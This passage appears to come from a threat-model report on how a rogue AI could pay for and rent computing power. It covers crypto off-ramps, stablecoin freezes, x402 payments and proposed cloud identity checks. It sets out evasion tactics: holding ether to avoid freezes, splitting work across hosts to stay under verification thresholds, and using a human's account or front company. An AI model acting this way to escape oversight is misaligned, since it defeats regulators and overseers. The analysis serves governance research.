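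Visa's *Crypto card activity rebounds, expands globally* describes cards with a built-in off-ramp, so the customer spends cryptocurrency but the merchant receives local currency through the usual system. Growth in stablecoin spending therefore doesn't necessarily mean that shops are keeping the coins. To spend this way, an AI would first have to get a card from an issuer.

Stablecoins also carry a risk that ether doesn't, because their issuers can freeze them. By Hodge's count, 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in Circle's stablecoin, USDC. An agent could limit the risk by keeping its savings in ether and swapping only enough for its next few purchases.

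### Identity rules for cloud companies

Governments have mostly proposed, rather than required, that cloud companies check customers' identities the way banks must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American providers verify their foreign customers' identities.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests requiring companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google to check the identity of any customer whose use of computing power exceeds a set threshold, ask what the project is for, and keep logs that regulators can inspect. They would have to refuse unverified customers above the threshold.

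The proposal would seriously hinder an AI trying to train a powerful successor. It would do little about one that rented eight processors, because its threshold is meant for the training of frontier systems. A larger AI might try to stay under the limit by splitting its work among many hosts, although some work, especially training, runs poorly when the machines are far apart. Regulators could detect the splitting only if the hosts compared their records.

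A rule requiring customers to identify themselves would not stop a person from renting computers and letting an AI use them. But it would give investigators the renter's name, and the AI would depend on that person's account.

### Which purchases still need an off-ramp

Off-ramps are avoidable for some of an AI's purchases, mostly the small ones:

| Purchase | Does the AI need an off-ramp? | Who could still refuse or intervene? |
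|---|---|---|
| Data, software tools or a model's answers through x402 | No | The seller, the facilitator and Circle |
| A small server from a host that takes coins | No | The host, perhaps after questions from its exchange |
| Remote work by a freelancer who takes coins | No | The freelancer |
| A large cluster from a major cloud company | Usually, unless a human lends it an account | The cloud company and the bank or card issuer |
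| Its own chips, electricity and premises | Usually, and it also needs a person or company to sign the contracts | The sellers, landlord, power company and bank |

An AI could keep running using only what the first two rows list, provided it had an income and its host did not interfere. To grow, it would soon need suppliers that expect ordinary money and a legally recognised customer. It could hire a person to set up a company and deal with those suppliers, but that person would then control the company's bank account.
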